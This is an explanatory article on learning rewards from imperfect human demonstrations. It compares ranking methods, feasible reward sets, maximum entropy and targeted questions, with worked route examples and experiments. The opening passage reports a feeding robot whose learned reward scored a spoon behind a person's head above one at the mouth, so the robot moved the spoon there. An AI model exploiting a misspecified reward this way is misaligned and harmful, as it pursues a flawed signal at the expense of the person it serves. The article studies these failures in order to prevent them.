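In nearly all the recordings of the feeding task, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The network learned to reward a smaller signed difference between spoon and mouth instead of a smaller distance. A spoon 10 cm in front of the mouth then scores −10 and a spoon at the mouth scores 0, so the better position correctly scores higher. But a spoon 10 cm behind the mouth scores +10, so the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head.

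The learned rewards scored these bad policies above the good ones, so the rewards were at fault, not the search for a policy. Errors in the comparisons made the policies worse, sometimes without lowering accuracy on new comparisons. Hiding relevant information also did harm, and success at feeding fell from 97 to 4 per cent when the network could not observe the food on the spoon.

More comparisons of the same kind would not have corrected the spoon error, because none would have shown a spoon behind the head. Tien and colleagues recommend wider coverage and further questions during training.

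### Keeping every reward that fits

T-REX returns one reward function even if others explain the ranking equally well. A *feasible reward set* instead contains every reward function consistent with the evidence. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) starts with an optimal expert and uses weaker demonstrators to shrink the set. It assumes that the observer knows an upper limit on how far each weaker demonstrator's performance falls below the optimal expert's.

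A weaker demonstrator can reveal a limit on how much better the best option is, which perfect choices leave open. Suppose an expert driver takes a 10-minute route instead of an 11-minute one. This shows only that an extra minute is not a benefit, so its cost could be zero or any positive number. If a second driver takes the 11-minute route, and the observer knows that this driver loses at most 0.5 points, the extra minute cannot cost more than 0.5 points. This works only where the weaker demonstrator acts differently from the expert and the limit on the loss is fairly tight.

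Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, drop the expert. Their method keeps a reward function R only if every demonstrator k satisfies

best achievable reward under R − demonstrator k's reward under R ≤ ε_k

where ε_k is the limit on that demonstrator's shortfall. To fix the scale, the rewards are non-negative and add up to 1. If the dynamics are known, the condition becomes a set of linear inequalities, which standard software can solve.

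Suppose Anna divides her trips equally between routes A and B, Ben divides his equally between A and C, and each falls short of the optimum by at most 0.2.

| Rewards for A, B, C | Anna's shortfall | Ben's shortfall | Who rules it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | Nobody |
| 0.3, 0.7, 0 | 0.2 | 0.55 | Ben |
| 0.3, 0, 0.7 | 0.55 | 0.2 | Anna |
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Nobody |

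Only the size of Anna's loss from taking route B matters, not whether she takes it because of a slip, a habit or a false belief. But if the observer sets the limits on loss too low, the method can rule out the true rewards. This happens if the true rewards are those in the first row and the observer assumes that Anna loses at most 0.1.

The set can still contain a reward function that ranks the best route worst, as in the last row. A reward function that gives all three routes equal rewards would also belong to the set, whatever the demonstrators did. Kim and colleagues therefore choose the reward function in the set that most favours the average demonstrator over a baseline known to be worse. If the baseline chooses routes at random, this rule selects the reward function in the first row.

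They measure error by how far truly optimal behaviour could fall short under any reward function left in the set. Adding a demonstrator never enlarges the set. The first guarantee says that

error ≤ distance from optimal behaviour to a mixture of the demonstrators + that mixture's average ε

and the observer can use whichever mixture gives the lowest total. The second guarantee does not require anyone to behave like the optimal demonstrator. Instead, for every seriously wrong reward function, some demonstrator's limit must be tight enough to exclude it.

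Even then, the error can be small only if at least one limit ε is small. Equal rewards always satisfy the limits, so rewards that very slightly favour the wrong route also satisfy them unless some ε is zero. A limit of zero means that the demonstrator is optimal, so the method can't guarantee exact recovery without an optimal demonstrator.

### Where the other methods keep an error

Kim and colleagues also prove that maximum-entropy and ranking methods can have a large, constant error even when their own error bound is arbitrarily small. The proofs use simple choices to show what goes wrong.

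Maximum entropy can give the wrong answer when some drivers' choices carry no information. Suppose one driver takes route A on 99 per cent of trips and has a limit of 0.01, while ten others always take route B and have a limit of 1, which excludes nothing. The first driver's choices and limit are enough to show that B can be better than A by at most about 0.01. A maximum-entropy observer who uses one β for everybody sees route B on 91 per cent of trips and infers that it is much better. Giving the ten drivers a lower β helps, but enough extra drivers would still outweigh the first one, however good that driver is. The proof of this requires every β to be above zero, so an observer who realised that a limit of 1 carries no information could avoid the error by setting β to zero for those drivers.

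The ranking example has three routes and four drivers. One driver always takes A, the best route. Two take B on nearly every trip, and one always takes C. The data contain three comparisons, which rank each of the first three drivers above the one who takes C. Two of these comparisons favour B and only one favours A, so the fitted reward function assigns all the reward to B.

This example is less damaging than it looks. It includes an optimal driver, whose limit of zero gives the feasible-set method the answer. It also leaves out the comparisons between the driver who takes A and the two who take B. A complete ranking would include these comparisons, and with them the same calculation gives all the reward to A. Still, as Kim and colleagues point out, complete rankings are hard to get when demonstrators are good at different things.

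Their experiments test that situation. In a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals, each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal. With the feasible-set method, the behaviour that was optimal under the inferred reward fell short by 0.389 with one demonstrator and by 0.043 with 20. With maximum entropy, the shortfall hardly changed, from 0.564 to 0.550. When each new demonstrator instead knew one more portal than the last, the shortfall reached 0.002 with the feasible-set method and 0.330 with maximum entropy, although by then the data included an optimal demonstrator.

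A second test used a small language model and arithmetic problems that required five software tools. Each of five simulated demonstrators could use one tool and wrote a placeholder in place of the others. The learned reward scored a correct answer higher than one with a single wrong tool 64 per cent of the time with one demonstrator and 75 per cent with five, while maximum entropy averaged 32 per cent. However, the baseline that the method treated as bad consisted of the same placeholders the demonstrators used, so the method had a strong hint about which parts of the demonstrations were wrong. Real mistakes are rarely marked in this way.

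The main practical difficulty is setting the limits. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while watching performance on validation tasks, but judging that performance requires some independent knowledge of what good behaviour is.

### Asking the person

A demonstration can leave a reward uncertain because the person couldn't attend to everything. Someone teaching a robot arm to carry coffee may keep the mug away from a laptop but forget about the mug's distance from people. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot resolves this uncertainty by showing the person two movements and asking which is better.

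The method first sorts the task's features into those the person taught well, those they taught poorly, and those that are irrelevant. It finds the poorly taught features from patterns of variation in the demonstrations and uses a language model to judge relevance. The robot then keeps its estimates for the well-taught features, assumes nothing about the poorly taught ones, and sets the weights on irrelevant features close to zero.

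Next, it chooses the question whose answer it expects to reduce its uncertainty about the weights the most.

Suppose the robot assigns equal probability to weights of +1 and −1 on distance from people. It would learn nothing about this weight from a person's choice between two movements that differ only in distance from the laptop. If the two movements instead differ by 2 units in distance from people, the Boltzmann formula with β = 1 predicts that a person with a weight of +1 will choose the more distant one 88 per cent of the time, and a person with a weight of −1 will choose it 12 per cent of the time. The person's choice then gives the robot 0.47 bits of information about the weight. If the person chooses the more distant movement, the probability that the weight is +1 rises to 88 per cent.

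This calculation needs a model of how people answer. Merker and colleagues use the Boltzmann formula, but give each feature its own β. In place of β times the value of a movement, they put

sum over features l of [ β_l × w_l × φ_l ]

where φ_l is the amount of feature l in a movement, w_l is its weight, and β_l is how much the person attends to it. The robot can tell the person which features to focus on, and then sets β_l to zero for the rest.

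If the person does not follow the instruction, the robot can learn the opposite of what the person wants. Suppose movement A stays further from people than movement B but passes closer to the laptop. Someone who was told to consider only people but can't ignore the laptop may choose B. The robot then treats this choice as evidence that the person wants the mug near people. Answers can also share a systematic bias, as ratings of language models do.

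In simulations with two tasks, the rewards learned by the method after five questions scored on average 13.0 per cent higher than those learned by standard question-asking. The largest gain was 30.8 per cent, after four questions. Telling the simulated person what to focus on helped at first, but when only one feature was poorly taught, further questions made the learned reward worse. Answers about people alone cannot show how to balance distance from people against distance from the laptop.

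Twelve people then answered ten questions in each of two versions of the coffee task, under four conditions. The improved starting beliefs and the instructions about what to focus on each significantly improved rewards, and together they helped more than their separate effects would suggest. The instructions also made the questions easier. To be able to check the answers, the researchers had told participants what to want. They had also given the robot the correct sorting of features, so the study tested the questions but not the diagnosis that precedes them. Some participants disliked focusing on one feature, and one said they preferred to balance the features themselves.

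### What each method still assumes

| Method | Data needed | Output | Remaining assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rankings | Attempts of varying quality, ranked by someone | One reward function | The ranking is mostly right, and what separates good attempts from bad ones still does so in new situations |
| Rankings from noise | Unranked demonstrations and a place to run a noisy copy | One reward function | Random actions make the behaviour worse |
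| Feasible sets | Demonstrators' behaviour, the dynamics and a limit on each shortfall | A set, from which a further rule can select one | No limit is too low, and the baseline used for selection is worse than the demonstrators |
| Targeted questions | Demonstrations, a list of features and the person's answers | A probability for each possible reward function | The list contains everything that matters, and people answer and direct their attention as the model predicts |

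Feasible sets require the fewest assumptions about why people make mistakes, but they also require the information that is hardest to get, which is how much a demonstrator loses under the unknown reward function. Rankings and answers are easier to collect, and they suit tasks that people judge better than they perform. They are less useful when a person has a false belief about the task, because that person may make the same mistake when comparing two attempts as when doing the task.
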